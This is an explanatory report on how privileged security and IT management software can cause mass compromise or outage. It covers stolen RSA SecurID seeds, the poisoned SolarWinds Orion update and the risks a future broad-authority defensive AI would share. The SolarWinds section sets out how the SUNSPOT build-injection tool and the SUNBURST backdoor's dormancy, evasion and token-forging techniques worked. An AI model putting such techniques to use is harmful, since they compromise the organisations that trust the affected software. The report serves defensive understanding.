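# Privileged security and IT management software as a cause of mass compromise and outage

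## Why security software is given deep access, and how that access fails

Privileged software has permission to read or change almost anything on the machines it runs on. It includes antivirus programs and the tools IT departments use to install programs, change settings and repair computers remotely. Organisations put these products on nearly all their endpoints, meaning the computers, servers and phones they manage. Security software needs this access because it has to open files to check them for malicious code and stop other programs to stop an attack.

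Security software needs deep access to protect a machine, but a program that can delete a virus can also delete payroll records. Anyone who takes control of the software gains that access, and an honest mistake by its maker can cause the same kind of damage. A bug can also be enough to let attackers in. *A critical exploit bypasses Microsoft Defender in Windows 11 and Windows 10* (Okemwa, 2026) reported a flaw in the antivirus that comes with Windows which gave attackers full control of the machine. One vendor may serve thousands of organisations, so the harm can reach all of them on the same day. This raises the questions of how the harm reaches so many organisations at once, what would have limited it, and whether the experience carries over to an AI system that people put in charge of defending computers.

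### The parts of a privileged product

Products differ, but four parts are common. The first is the sensor, which runs on each endpoint, records events such as programs starting and files changing, and can intervene. (Vendors often call it an "agent", but here that word means an AI model that takes actions through software tools.) According to the security company CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), its Falcon sensor keeps a local record of activity, compares live events with patterns of known attacker behaviour, and can block a malicious program or keep a harmful file from being written to disk.

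The management console is the server or cloud service from which an administrator sends commands to every endpoint. Microsoft's documentation for the Defender console lists actions such as cutting a device off from the network and restricting which programs may run on it. An analyst can also open a remote shell, a window for typing commands on the distant machine. According to Microsoft, the analyst can use it to fetch files from the machine, place files on it and run scripts from a library shared across the organisation. The analyst's role limits which commands are available, one user can open at most five sessions at a time, and the console logs each command. According to the same documentation, cancelling a command in the console does not stop it on the endpoint, so a change already under way may continue.

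General IT management consoles get access at least as deep as security software does. The *JCDC Remote Monitoring & Management Cyber Defense Plan* (2023), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines remote monitoring and management software as software that continuously checks a machine's health and lets a remote operator change that machine's security settings, applications and user accounts with nobody at the keyboard.

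The update channel is the route by which the vendor delivers new code or settings. Security vendors use it often because attackers keep changing their methods. CrowdStrike uses it to send new releases of its sensor and, between releases, new patterns from the cloud that it calls Rapid Response Content. CrowdStrike classes this content as configuration data, not code, but it can still cause failures because the sensor has to interpret it, and new data can put old code in a situation nobody tested. An intruder who controls the channel can also do damage by withholding updates. CISA's *Defending Against Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2021) points out that this leaves customers open to attacks the updates would have stopped.

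The last part is the vendor's store of secrets. It holds the cryptographic keys that mark an update as genuine and the credentials that sensors and consoles use to authenticate each other. If the product checks logins, the store may also hold the values used to generate customers' login codes. Anyone with a copy of these secrets can impersonate the vendor or a customer's own staff. The store is on the vendor's premises, where customers can't monitor or secure it.

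### Kernel mode and user mode

How much a sensor can do depends largely on where in the operating system it runs. Microsoft's *User mode and kernel mode* describes the two modes that a Windows computer's processor switches between. Ordinary programs run in user mode. Each has its own private memory, so one program cannot alter another's data, and if it crashes, the rest of the machine keeps running. The kernel, the core of the operating system, runs in kernel mode, where all code shares a single memory space. A kernel driver, a component that extends the kernel, is not isolated from the other code there. If it crashes, the whole machine stops.

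Security vendors accept that risk for several reasons, which Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* set out in July 2024:

- A kernel driver can load early in the start-up sequence, before malicious software that tries to get in ahead of ordinary programs.
- The kernel notifies drivers across the whole system when a program starts or a file changes.
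- A driver can block an action before it happens, where a later report would only describe the damage.
- A product in the kernel is harder to switch off, even for an intruder who has gained administrator rights.

Speed is a further reason, mainly for inspecting heavy network traffic, though Microsoft thinks much of that work could run well outside the kernel.

*Standing on the Windows platform, waiting for change*, by the British security company Sophos, describes the five kernel drivers in its Windows product in 2024: one for early startup, two that intercept file and program activity, and two that intercept network traffic. The main anti-malware driver can suspend a program's action until a separate Sophos service returns a decision. The rest of the machine therefore sometimes has to wait for the security product, and is affected if the decision is wrong or never arrives.

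The strongest reason Sophos gives for kernel access is that a kernel driver can terminate any program, including the specially protected processes in which security products run, and malware campaigns commonly exploit this. As long as attackers can get into the kernel, security software that stays out of it is at a disadvantage.

Kernel access also makes security software less resilient, because kernel code cannot fail and restart the way an ordinary program can. Microsoft advised vendors to keep only a minimal sensor in the kernel, to collect data and enforce decisions, and to handle updates and read new content in user mode, where recovery is possible. Microsoft has a commercial interest here, since it makes both Windows and a competing security product. CrowdStrike replied that Windows still needed significant work before a robust product could do without a kernel driver. Both positions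 can be true, and together they suggest that vendors needed the kernel partly because Windows offered them too little outside it. That is now changing. Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) announced the general release of a user-mode alternative in November 2026, and eight vendors' coming products will rely far less on kernel drivers, though the move is only partial, as Cimpanu (2026) reported in *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel*.

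### Why customers install updates unread

Before an endpoint accepts new code, it usually checks a digital signature. *Security Considerations for Code Signing* (Cooper, Regenscheid and colleagues, 2018), a white paper from the US standards institute NIST and the National Security Agency, describes how this works. The signer creates a pair of mathematically linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. Often an outside certification authority confirms the signer's identity and ties it to the public key. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature over the finished code, and the customer's machine uses the public key to check that the signature matches. If anyone has altered the code after it was signed, the check fails.

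A valid signature shows that the code has not changed since it was signed and that whoever signed it controlled the private key. Signers may well review the code first, and operating system makers often approve and sign drivers themselves, but the signature does not show that the code is safe.

Two of the threats that Cooper and colleagues list bear directly on mass compromise. Someone who steals the private key can sign anything. An intruder who gets into the vendor's development systems may not need the key, because the vendor's own staff or machines will sign the malicious code along with the legitimate code. In that second case, the customer installs the malicious code even though every check at the customer's end works as designed.

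Hardly any customers could inspect updates themselves. Vendors normally ship compiled machine code, which takes specialists so long to analyse that the next update would arrive before they finished. Delaying updates is also risky, because attackers have long exploited known flaws that organisations had failed to fix. Prompt updating is the standard defence against those attacks, but it leaves customers open to supply chain attacks, in which an intruder compromises software before it reaches the customer. CISA's *Securing the Software Supply Chain* (2023) observes that supply chain attacks undermine trust in the patching systems that guard against the older attacks. Most customers install updates at once and accept the risk that something has gone wrong at the vendor, which is probably the right choice for most of them on most days.

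### Least privilege, depth and reach

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for computer security. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main reason was to limit the damage from an accident or error. Least privilege also reduces interactions among privileged programs and leaves fewer programs to audit when a privilege is misused.

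The rule of least privilege is easy to apply to a word processor. It helps less with a security product, because the job is to inspect everything and stop anything, and even the minimum privileges for that are very broad. The rule can still rule out some unnecessary access. CISA notes that even products that could work with fewer privileges often request more by default so that they will run on any customer's network, and that customers often accept the default without looking further. The job can also differ from machine to machine. A hospital might want a suspicious laptop cut off from the network at once, but not want the same done to the server that controls all its logins. In 2026 Microsoft offered, as a preview, a setting that lets an organisation tailor Defender's high-impact actions on its most critical systems.

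Two more of the eight principles are relevant here. Separation of privilege means requiring two separately held keys, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to compromise what they protect. Least common mechanism means minimising what all users share and depend on, since a mistake in it can harm every one of them. Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about people sharing one computer, but their concern extends easily to thousands of organisations sharing one vendor's update channel. They thought the principles served best as warnings rather than absolute rules, and that when a design violates one, somebody should check that the resulting trouble is accounted for or unimportant.

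Least privilege limits depth, which is how much a product can do on one machine, and least common mechanism limits reach, which is how many machines or organisations one secret, update or command can affect. A disk repair tool that a dentist installs by hand on a single computer may run in the kernel and be able to wipe the disk, so it has great depth but a reach of one. A calendar app that updates itself on a million phones has enormous reach, but if it can touch only its own data, a bad update loses people's appointments and little else. If the dental practice hires a firm that manages its computers, and those of several hundred other small businesses, from one console with full administrator rights, that console has both great depth and wide reach.

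Such a firm is called a managed service provider. CISA's 2023 plan cites an estimate that about 90% of small and medium-sized US businesses use managed service providers to supplement their own IT, though this does not mean that a provider holds administrator rights over every machine in those businesses. CISA warns that an intruder who exploits the management software can get into a provider's servers and from there into thousands of customers' networks.

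Distinguishing depth from reach helps in judging remedies. Moving a sensor out of the kernel reduces its depth, so a fault in the sensor is less likely to crash the machine, but leaves its reach unchanged. A user-mode product that can delete files on every customer's endpoints could still delete them all in one afternoon.

### Four routes to mass harm

Privileged software has harmed many organisations at once by at least four routes:

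1. Stolen secrets: an intruder copies secrets that a vendor holds for its customers and can use them against the customers' own defences, the danger that followed the 2011 breach of RSA, maker of the SecurID login token.
2. A poisoned update: an intruder plants malicious code in a product before the vendor signs and ships it, as happened to the network management product SolarWinds Orion in 2020.
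3. Misused commands: an intruder gains control of management consoles and sends harmful orders through their normal functions, as happened with the remote management product Kaseya VSA in 2021.
4. A faulty update: the vendor itself ships a defective file and sensors everywhere load it, as happened at CrowdStrike in 2024.

Only the first three routes need an attacker, so a vendor that keeps every intruder out could still stop its customers' machines through the fourth. The routes can also combine. For instance, a stolen signing key is a secret used mainly to make a poisoned update look genuine.

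All four matter for broad-authority defensive AI, meaning an AI system that is allowed to watch and act on many organisations' computers in order to protect them. Such a system would have depth and reach by design. The definition excludes a chatbot that explains security alerts to an analyst, because it cannot act, and an AI agent that works only inside one company. A broad-authority system would still need sensors, updates, secrets and a way to send commands. It would add a model to choose the commands, which an administrator or a fixed rule usually does today.

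There are several kinds of evidence on how such a system might fail. Case reports can show that a route to mass harm exists and how the harm unfolded, but not how often to expect it. Measurements can estimate frequency and cost for the products and years they cover. Mathematical models show what follows from stated assumptions about shared failure. Experiments show how particular AI systems behave under conditions the experimenters chose, which may be quite different from those of a live network.

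## Stolen secrets: the RSA SecurID breach of 2011

RSA, a security company owned by the data storage firm EMC, made a small device called the SecurID token, which many companies, banks and government agencies gave their staff for logging in remotely. The token shows a number, which the user types in along with a PIN. It can't read or delete anything on a computer. In March 2011 intruders broke into RSA and copied data about the tokens. According to RSA, somebody used that data in May in an attack on the US defence contractor Lockheed Martin.

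### How a token works

Each token contains a clock and a long secret number called a seed. Every 60 seconds, the token runs the seed and the time through a fixed formula and displays the result as a short code, typically six digits. The token does not need to communicate with anything, because the customer's login server has its own clock and copy of the seed and can compute the same code to check that the two match.

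The formula f is public, as Route Fifty's *RSA confirms its tokens used in Lockheed hack* explained, so the protection depends entirely on keeping the seed secret. Seeing one code does not help an attacker without the seed predict the next, and a blind guess at six digits succeeds about one time in a million. An attacker who has the seed can compute every code the token will ever show without access to the token, and the server cannot distinguish those codes from the token's own.

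The attacker still needs the user's name and PIN, and has to know which of the stolen seeds belongs to that user's token. Attackers often get names and PINs by tricking people or recording what they type. A few codes captured from the user are enough to identify the seed. If an attacker had 40 million seeds, roughly the number of hardware tokens in use at the time, one six-digit code would match about 40 of them by chance, but two codes from different minutes would almost certainly match only the right one.

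SecurID's underlying weakness is that the token and the server need the same secret, called the seed. With digital signatures, a customer's server would need only a public key, but a SecurID server has to hold the seed itself. A thief who broke into one customer's server would get only that customer's seeds. But RSA loaded the seeds into the tokens when it made them, and it kept its own records of them.

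### The break-in

The attack began with an email titled "2011 Recruitment Plan". Uri Rivner of RSA, quoted in iTnews' *Phishing and Flash flaw bagged RSA*, said the attackers sent it to two small groups of fairly junior employees. The spam filter put it in the junk folder, but one employee retrieved it and opened it. The attached spreadsheet exploited a flaw in Adobe Flash to install a program that gave the intruders control of the PC. Adobe did not release a fix until 21 March, according to eWeek's *RSA's SecurID Breach Started with Phishing Email* (2011), so prompt patching would not have helped.

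The email turned up months later. Mikko Hyppönen (2011), in *How We Found the File That Was Used to Hack RSA*, described how a colleague at the Finnish security company F-Secure found it among tens of millions of malware samples. Somebody, most likely an employee of EMC or RSA, had uploaded it to a public scanning service on 19 March. It was dated 3 March and contained one line of text asking the reader to open the attached file. If this email let the intruders in, they spent at most two weeks inside the network, not the several months that an analyst briefed by RSA had thought probable.

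From the first PC, the intruders collected passwords and moved up to accounts with more privileges until they could reach the servers they wanted. They gathered the data on another machine inside RSA, encrypted it and sent it to a hacked computer at a hosting company. RSA noticed only at this last stage, too late to stop the theft. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, pointed out to eWeek that RSA sold systems that spot abnormal user behaviour and ask those users to prove their identity, but had not applied those techniques to its own network.

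### What RSA told its customers

RSA announced the breach on 17 March in an open letter from its executive chairman, Art Coviello. The letter said that the intruders had taken information related to SecurID. RSA was confident that this information did not allow a "successful direct attack" on any SecurID customer, but said it could make the tokens less effective "as part of a broader attack". This wording is consistent with the theft of the seeds, since a thief who has them still needs a PIN and a user name, but also with the theft of something much less serious.

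RSA's *Required Actions for SecurID Installations* urged customers to enforce strong PINs, remind staff not to give their credentials to anyone without checking who was asking, and keep help desks from leaking useful information. It also recommended least privilege for security administrators and closer monitoring of changes in users' access rights. Much of this would protect the information that a thief who had the seeds would still need. But the note did not mention seeds or tell customers to replace their tokens.

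Customers wanted to know whether their own seeds had been stolen. RSA included almost exactly that question in its list of frequently asked questions, and answered that an attack would need further information that only customers held. Carr (2011), in *Breach of Trust*, took this to mean that the thieves had everything RSA had. That goes further than RSA's wording, but customers who get that reply to a yes-or-no question have good reason to assume the worst. Carr also complained that RSA had described SecurID data in its March letter as only some of what the intruders took, but mentioned nothing else in a June letter and did not explain the change.

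RSA said it withheld details because a fuller account would help attackers. Other groups might have learned from one, but the thieves already knew what they had copied, and customers had to decide whether to pay for new tokens or suspend remote access. RSA did talk to many of them directly. In *Season 3 / Episode 117* of the podcast Malicious Life, from 2021, two former executives recalled speaking to hundreds of customers, and one said that about 1,200 of the company's 2,400 employees had dropped their normal work within a week. The public and customers too small to get a frank call had only the letter and the note.

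### The attack on Lockheed Martin

On 21 May, nine weeks after RSA's letter, Lockheed Martin found an intruder in its network. Lockheed Martin (2011) said a week later that its security team had detected the attack "almost immediately" and that no customer, program or employee personal data had been compromised.

"We almost missed it," Steve Adegbite, a director of cybersecurity at Lockheed, later said in Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013). The intruder was using valid credentials, and the team at first thought the account belonged to a new person in the department. Threatpost's *How the RSA Attackers Swung and Missed at Lockheed Martin*, covering a talk by Adegbite, reported that the attackers had first broken into one of Lockheed's suppliers, then logged in to Lockheed as an authenticated user and begun removing data in stages. If so, the attack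 had gone further than the first announcement suggested. Lockheed's statement may still have been accurate, because it ruled out only the loss of particular kinds of data.

Lockheed treated an intrusion as a chain of seven steps, from reconnaissance to taking the data out, and tried to break the chain before the last one. The token was one obstacle along the way. When it failed, staff who monitored authenticated users noticed that this one was behaving oddly. This is a good argument for not relying on any one product to decide who is trustworthy, but it is weaker evidence that other customers would have been safe. Lockheed was a major defence contractor with a dedicated team looking for this kind of attack, and by its own director's account the team nearly missed it. A regional bank with the same tokens might have kept mistaking the intruder for a new employee.

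### Who else was attacked

RSA confirmed the connection to Lockheed on 2 June, as ITPro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011) reported. In an open letter on 6 June, Coviello wrote that the attack on Lockheed was the only confirmed use of the stolen data. Four months later he told Congress in *Written Testimony* (Coviello, 2011) that RSA knew of one organisation where the stolen information had been a factor in an attack, and that this organisation had reported the attack as unsuccessful.

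Press reports also named L-3 Communications and Northrop Grumman, two other large defence contractors, as targets. Softpedia's *RSA Offers to Replace All SecurID Tokens Following Lockheed Martin Attack* noted that of the three, only the Lockheed attack had been publicly confirmed. The evidence on L-3 was an internal company email that reportedly mentioned duplicate SecurID tokens. RSA's June letter did not discuss L-3.

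General Keith Alexander, who ran US Cyber Command, told the Senate that "at least one" defence contractor had fallen victim to intruders with counterfeit credentials after the RSA breach (*Statement of General Keith B. Alexander*, 2012). He also said that intruders had breached the systems of "some" users outside the Defense Department, which suggests more than one, but he named nobody. According to Breaking Defense (2012), he told the senators that China was behind the theft from RSA.

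### Whether the thieves could use the seeds

RSA never said publicly in 2011 that the intruders had taken seeds, though most outside observers assumed so. Sophos had suspected it from the start and thought the attack on Lockheed supported the suspicion. Ten years later Sam Curry, who had been RSA's chief technology officer, gave a different account on the Malicious Life podcast. He said the thieves had copied only part of the SecurID data, which was useless without an encryption key. They attacked again five weeks later and failed because RSA's systems were still shut down. RSA at first assumed they wanted the rest of the file. In October 2011 it found evidence that they had come back for the key, which suggested they had never had it. Curry called the breach "probably a non-event". RSA decided not to announce the finding because customers had already dealt with the risk and more news might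 do further harm.

This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the record. RSA had confirmed in June that information taken in March played a part in the attack on Lockheed, an admission it had no commercial reason to invent. Alexander was still speaking of counterfeit credentials in March 2012, months after RSA had supposedly changed its mind. But his descriptions of what was stolen are loose. He refers to a compromised algorithm in one place and stolen certificates in another, and neither is a seed. Lockheed's position is also in some doubt. MajorGeeks' *Lockheed Martin "almost missed" hacker intrusion* (2013) reported Adegbite as noting that his company had never said the attack was related to RSA, while Threatpost's report linked the two directly.

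It still seems more likely that the thieves stole usable seeds, but Curry's version can't be ruled out. If the stolen file was encrypted, RSA's silence in March would also be easier to defend, because a full public account might have told the thieves what they still needed.

### Repair and cost

The seed in a hardware token is fixed for the life of the token, so the remedy for stolen seeds is to manufacture new tokens and send them to people, which takes far longer than changing a password. In June RSA offered replacements to customers that used SecurID to protect intellectual property and corporate networks. It offered businesses with many consumers, such as online banks, extra checks on risky transactions instead. Coviello told the *Wall Street Journal* that RSA was ready to replace tokens for "virtually every customer we have", according to *RSA Security offers to replace SecurID tokens*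 (2011).

According to press accounts, Lockheed replaced about 45,000 tokens and reset passwords for some 133,000 people. Softpedia reported that the company's staff had no remote access for a week. Cyber Command had every RSA token in the Defense Department replaced. Alexander said the department had seen no related intrusions, and partly credited the replacement.

On the day of the disclosure, EMC (2011) told investors that it expected no material effect on its financial results. Four months later, EMC (2011) reported a special charge of $66.3 million for RSA in the second quarter, about a third of the security division's revenue for that quarter. The division's revenue still grew by 13% from a year earlier, so customers had not left in large numbers by then. The charge turned out to be too high. In its outlook for 2012, which StorageNewsletter's *EMC* (2012) reproduced, EMC expected to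 release an excess reserve worth about 0.1% of $22 billion in revenue, or very roughly $20 million. These figures exclude customers' own costs from staff time, lost remote access and investigations, for which no public total seems to exist.

### Reach without access

Thousands of organisations let RSA hold secrets that their own login servers treated as proof of identity, so one break-in at RSA weakened a defence at all of them. SecurID gave RSA much less access to customers' computers than an antivirus program with a kernel driver gives its vendor. RSA could not send commands to those computers or delete their files. The breach reached so many organisations because RSA stored secrets for all of them, and securing the software on customers' machines would not have reduced that reach. The same reasoning applies to any party that keeps credentials for many organisations in one place, including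 the operator of a defensive AI.

A poisoned update installs itself wherever customers accept it, but a thief with stolen seeds has to attack each victim separately, finding users, PINs and a way in. This probably helps explain why a theft that may have exposed tens of millions of tokens led to only one publicly confirmed attack. The thieves' aims also matter. Coviello thought they were after defence secrets, and spies of that kind have little interest in most SecurID customers. A criminal gang with the same data might have attacked more of them.

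Vendors still keep stores like this. In September 2025 SonicWall, which makes firewalls (devices that filter the traffic entering and leaving a network), announced that intruders had accessed backup copies of customers' firewall settings in its cloud service. Like RSA, it understated the problem at first, saying that fewer than 5% of its firewalls were affected. In October, after an investigation with the security firm Mandiant, it said that the intruders had accessed the backup files of every customer that had used the service. The files contained encrypted credentials and details of how each firewall was set up, and SonicWall warned that having them could increase the risk of targeted attacks. The repair was easier than in 2011, because customers could reset the passwords and keys themselves, but they had to do it firewall by firewall.

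## A poisoned update: the SolarWinds Orion compromise

SolarWinds, a software company in Texas, makes Orion, which IT departments use to monitor and manage their networks. In spring 2020 it unknowingly released Orion updates containing a backdoor, a hidden program that let outsiders control the server running Orion. In April 2021 the US and British governments attributed the operation to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR, according to MITRE's *SolarWinds Compromise* (2023), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Thousands of Orion customers installed the backdoor themselves during routine maintenance, whereas the thieves who robbed RSA still had to break into each customer's network.

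### What an Orion server holds

Orion collects readings from an organisation's routers, servers and applications so that staff can see what is slow or broken, and it can change the settings of network equipment. It has to log in to these systems, so the Orion server holds passwords and other secrets for much of the network. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* explains that administrators commonly gave Orion "pervasive privileges" because it had to monitor so many kinds of equipment. Anyone who controlled the Orion server could use its accounts wherever the network trusted them.

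Orion ran as an ordinary program, outside the kernel. Its deep access to other systems came from the passwords it held, so moving security products out of the kernel, as Microsoft now encourages, would have made no difference to this compromise.

Agencies throughout the US federal government used Orion, according to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. To update it, customers only had to log in to a SolarWinds website, type a password and wait for the update to arrive on their servers, according to WHYY's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack*.

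### Tampering with the build

Early accounts dated the break-in at SolarWinds to September 2019. Maccaglia, who worked on the incident for RSA, gave the date as 4 September in *Sunburst Analysis*. But in *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, from May 2021, SolarWinds said that the intruders had used compromised credentials to study its development systems and email for at least nine months before October 2019, which puts their arrival at about January of that year. SolarWinds never established how they got in. It thought the most likely ways were an unknown flaw in another company's product, guessed passwords or a deceived employee, and it ruled out a known flaw that it had failed to patch.

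In October 2019 the intruders tested whether they could insert code into Orion. They then prepared a tool, which investigators named SUNSPOT, for the real insertion. It contains a timestamp of 20 February 2020.

SUNSPOT exploited the way companies produce software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and keep it in a shared store called a repository. A build server then runs a compiler, a program that turns the source code into the finished product. SUNSPOT ran on SolarWinds' build server. According to CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, written while the company was helping SolarWinds investigate, it worked like this:

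1. Every second, it checked whether the compiler was running.
2. If so, it checked whether the product under construction was Orion.
3. If it was, SUNSPOT replaced one source file with a version that contained the backdoor, which investigators named SUNBURST, before the compiler read the file.
4. When the compiler had finished, SUNSPOT put the original file back.

The intruders took several precautions against a failed build, which would have sent developers looking for the cause. SUNSPOT replaced the file only if it exactly matched the version they had prepared for. They wrote their code to avoid triggering compiler warnings. They could also make SUNSPOT finish its current job before quitting, because killing it halfway might have left a half-changed file. CrowdStrike concluded that the intruders already understood how SolarWinds built Orion when they wrote SUNSPOT.

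SolarWinds found no changes in its source code repository, so reviewing the code stored there would not have revealed the backdoor. The intruders had probably read the code, since SolarWinds found that they had moved files it believed contained source code. Maccaglia also thought they must have had the source, because the backdoor was tied into other parts of Orion in a way that a component swapped in from outside could not have been. He called the weeks between the creation of SUNSPOT and the first release a critical phase, when effective checks on the finished software would have stopped the attack.

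### A genuine signature on altered code

SolarWinds signed a backdoored component on 24 March 2020, according to FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), the first public report on the attack. In Maccaglia's timeline, customers could download it two days later. SolarWinds signed more altered updates up to May and released the affected versions between March and June.

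SUNSPOT changed the code before SolarWinds signed it, so the altered updates passed every customer's signature check and the intruders did not need to steal or forge a key. Detecting the change required comparing the finished product with the source code, which customers did not have. SolarWinds has since begun building its software in three separate environments and comparing the results, one of several later safeguards for software builds.

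Customers who installed updates promptly were therefore more exposed than those who put them off. The usual reasons for prompt updating still applied, however, and CISA advised agencies that put Orion back into service to install its future updates within 48 hours of release.

### From the Orion server to the mailboxes

After installation, SUNBURST did nothing for a randomly chosen period of 12 to 14 days, so an administrator who tested the update on a spare machine for a week would have seen only Orion working normally. According to FireEye, the backdoor also stayed inactive on any machine outside an organisation's managed network, and it checked for antivirus programs and analysts' tools. If it found certain ones, it waited and tried again later. It also disabled some security services. Maccaglia decoded a list of names of networks on which it would not run. Some of these were probably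 SolarWinds' own internal networks, where a developer might have noticed it.

After passing these checks, SUNBURST looked up an internet address that the intruders controlled. The lookup contained the victim's network name in coded form, so the intruders could identify the victim and choose which of thousands of organisations to target. Their reply could shut the backdoor down permanently or direct it to a second server, from which they could send commands, including ones to run programs, copy and delete files, and restart the machine.

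The intruders used SUNBURST mainly as a way into the networks they chose. Once in, they installed other tools on the Orion server, collected passwords and moved on to other machines. FireEye found that they preferred to use legitimate credentials and removed their backdoors once they had ordinary remote access. In many cases they set up separate servers for each victim, with names copied from the victim's own machines and locations in the victim's country.

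The intruders' next target was often the identity system. Many organisations run a server that lets staff log in once to use outside services such as cloud email. The server issues a signed token, which the email service accepts as proof of the employee's identity. CISA found that the intruders used high-level privileges to obtain the key that signs these tokens, which let them forge their own. The forged tokens looked genuine to the email service, and MITRE notes that they also bypassed the second login factor. In effect, the intruders had repeated the RSA theft inside individual organisations by copying a secret that let them impersonate anyone whose identity the server could confirm.

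The intruders used the tokens to read email. The accounts CISA saw targeted included those of IT staff and incident responders, so the intruders might have been reading victims' emails about the clean-up. CISA told organisations to discuss it over separate channels.

### How many organisations the intruders exploited

The number of organisations involved shrinks at each stage:

- SolarWinds notified about 33,000 Orion customers, according to Security Affairs' *SolarWinds confirmes 18,000 customers may have been impacted*.
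- Up to 18,000 of them had downloaded an affected version.
- The intruders went on to compromise about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies. Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber, gave these figures in the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (2021).

Some of the 18,000 customers who downloaded the update never installed it. Others ran Orion on a server with no internet access, so the backdoor could not contact the intruders. Most of the rest did not interest them. SolarWinds estimated from a sample of internet lookup records that the intruders had hacked fewer than 100 customers through SUNBURST. The company had an interest in reporting a low number, but the government's count is similar.

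The two counts aren't quite comparable, since the government's may include victims that the SVR entered without using Orion. Press reporting in January 2021, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Latest on the SVR's SolarWinds Hack* (2021), put the total at up to 250 networks. Every count may also omit some victims. Neuberger expected that investigators might find more, and GAO reported that agencies' uneven record-keeping limited the evidence. Even 250 would be about 1.4% of the 18,000, and the White House figures come to about 0.6%.

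The proportion was this low because spying takes a lot of skilled labour. Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, told senators that the intruders would spend three hours in his company's network one day, stay away for a week and come back for another couple of hours, according to Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for ‘several months’ in FireEye’s network*. He said FireEye was not "a full-time job" for them because they had broken into at least 60 other organisations. Each extra victim also added a security team that might notice something.

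The update channel did not keep the number low. SUNBURST could delete files and restart machines, and an attacker seeking maximum disruption would have had little reason to be selective. Neuberger said a compromise on this scale was more than espionage because it could "become disruptive".

On 13 December 2020 CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect affected Orion systems. Organisations that had received the backdoor but saw no further activity still had to confirm its absence by forensic analysis, rebuild Orion and change every password Orion had used. CISA warned that organisations where the intruders had gone further might have to rebuild their whole environment. Neuberger called the identity part of a network the hardest to clean up.

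### How the intruders stayed hidden

A monitoring server contacts equipment all over the network, often using privileged accounts, so an intruder on that server can do much the same without standing out. SUNBURST also disguised its messages as those of the Orion Improvement Program, a legitimate Orion service, and stored the information it gathered in Orion's configuration files. Maccaglia wrote that in his experience analysts who notice suspicious traffic from a network monitoring system rarely look further, because they consider any anomaly from such a system "somewhat 'normal'".

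That is one practitioner's impression, but it fits the record. Lockheed Martin's staff caught the intruder in 2011 because a user was behaving oddly. Odd behaviour is much harder to define for a program whose job is to connect to everything.

The intruders worked from servers inside the United States, and Neuberger said that the intelligence agencies could see little of the private networks there. The Washington Times (2021) reported that Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, complained that the government's multibillion-dollar cybersecurity operation had not detected the attack.

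The Justice Department came close to discovering the compromise earlier in 2020. Investigators looking into a breach of one of its servers suspected a flaw in the SolarWinds software, according to a *Wired* article quoted in beSpacific's *The Untold Story of the Boldest Supply-Chain Hack Ever*. The department's team contacted SolarWinds and pointed to a specific file, but the company's engineers could not find a vulnerability in their code, and the exchange stopped after some weeks. If the engineers were checking the source code in the repository, they would have found nothing, because SUNSPOT changed the code only during builds.

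### How FireEye found the backdoor

FireEye, which investigates breaches for other companies, discovered the attack after becoming a victim itself. In November 2020 an analyst followed up a routine alert about a new phone registered to receive an employee's login codes. An intruder had registered the phone. FireEye found that somebody had stolen the tools it used to test customers' security, and it announced the theft in early December, as CyberScoop reported. It traced the break-in to Orion, told SolarWinds, and published its findings on 13 December.

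The alert concerned a login and had nothing to do with Orion or its traffic. The company that received it investigates intrusions as its business and had strong reason to keep looking until it found the source. Few of the other 18,000 customers had comparable skills, so the discovery is weak evidence of how soon a typical customer would have found the backdoor alone.

Within two days of FireEye's report, several companies had worked together to redirect the domain name that SUNBURST contacted. The domain now led to one of the IP addresses that the intruders had programmed the backdoor to treat as a signal to shut down. This disabled copies still waiting for instructions, but it did not remove the intruders from networks where they had already moved on to other tools.

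### Who was to blame

Neuberger divided the explanation into "them and us": a skilled and patient attacker, and a country that could not see what was happening on its own networks. A month later, officials in the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials* (2021) said their review had found "significant gaps" in federal defences. Others put more of the blame on SolarWinds. Carolyn Maloney, who chaired the House Oversight Committee, released a presentation by Ian Thornton-Trump, a former SolarWinds employee. The committee Democrats' *Oversight and Homeland Security Committees Discussed Next Steps* (2021) said the presentation showed that private companies needed to be accountable for their part in the attack.

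SolarWinds emphasised the attackers' skill and called their techniques novel and typical of a state. But George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, told the Senate in *Testimony on Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threats* (2021) that the campaign combined methods his company had watched adversaries use for years. The attackers built SUNSPOT with unusual care, but they also got into some victims' systems by guessing passwords.

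The best evidence that the SVR would have found another way in comes from the victims it did not reach through Orion. CISA investigated cases in which the victim did not use Orion, or had it but showed no sign that anyone had exploited it. In some, the intruders had guessed passwords or found badly protected administrator accounts. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thought they might have used "up to a dozen different means" of getting into networks, according to Lincoln Daily News' *SolarWinds, Microsoft, FireEye, CrowdStrike defend actions in major hack* (2021). For an agency whose mail the SVR badly wanted to read, doing without Orion might only have delayed a break-in. But guessing passwords gets an attacker into one organisation at a time, whereas the Orion update put a backdoor into thousands of networks. The SVR's determination therefore explains why some victims lost their secrets,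 but does much less to excuse the number exposed.

Customers could have limited the damage. After the attack, CISA advised them to give Orion's accounts only the privileges they needed, keep cloud accounts out of on-premises Orion servers, and block the servers' traffic to and from the internet. SolarWinds' analysis implies that blocking this traffic would have been enough to stop SUNBURST, since the backdoor was useless without an internet connection. That defence works even against an update with a genuine signature. Before December 2020, though, few customers had much reason to adopt it, because they trusted Orion and had bought it to connect it to everything.

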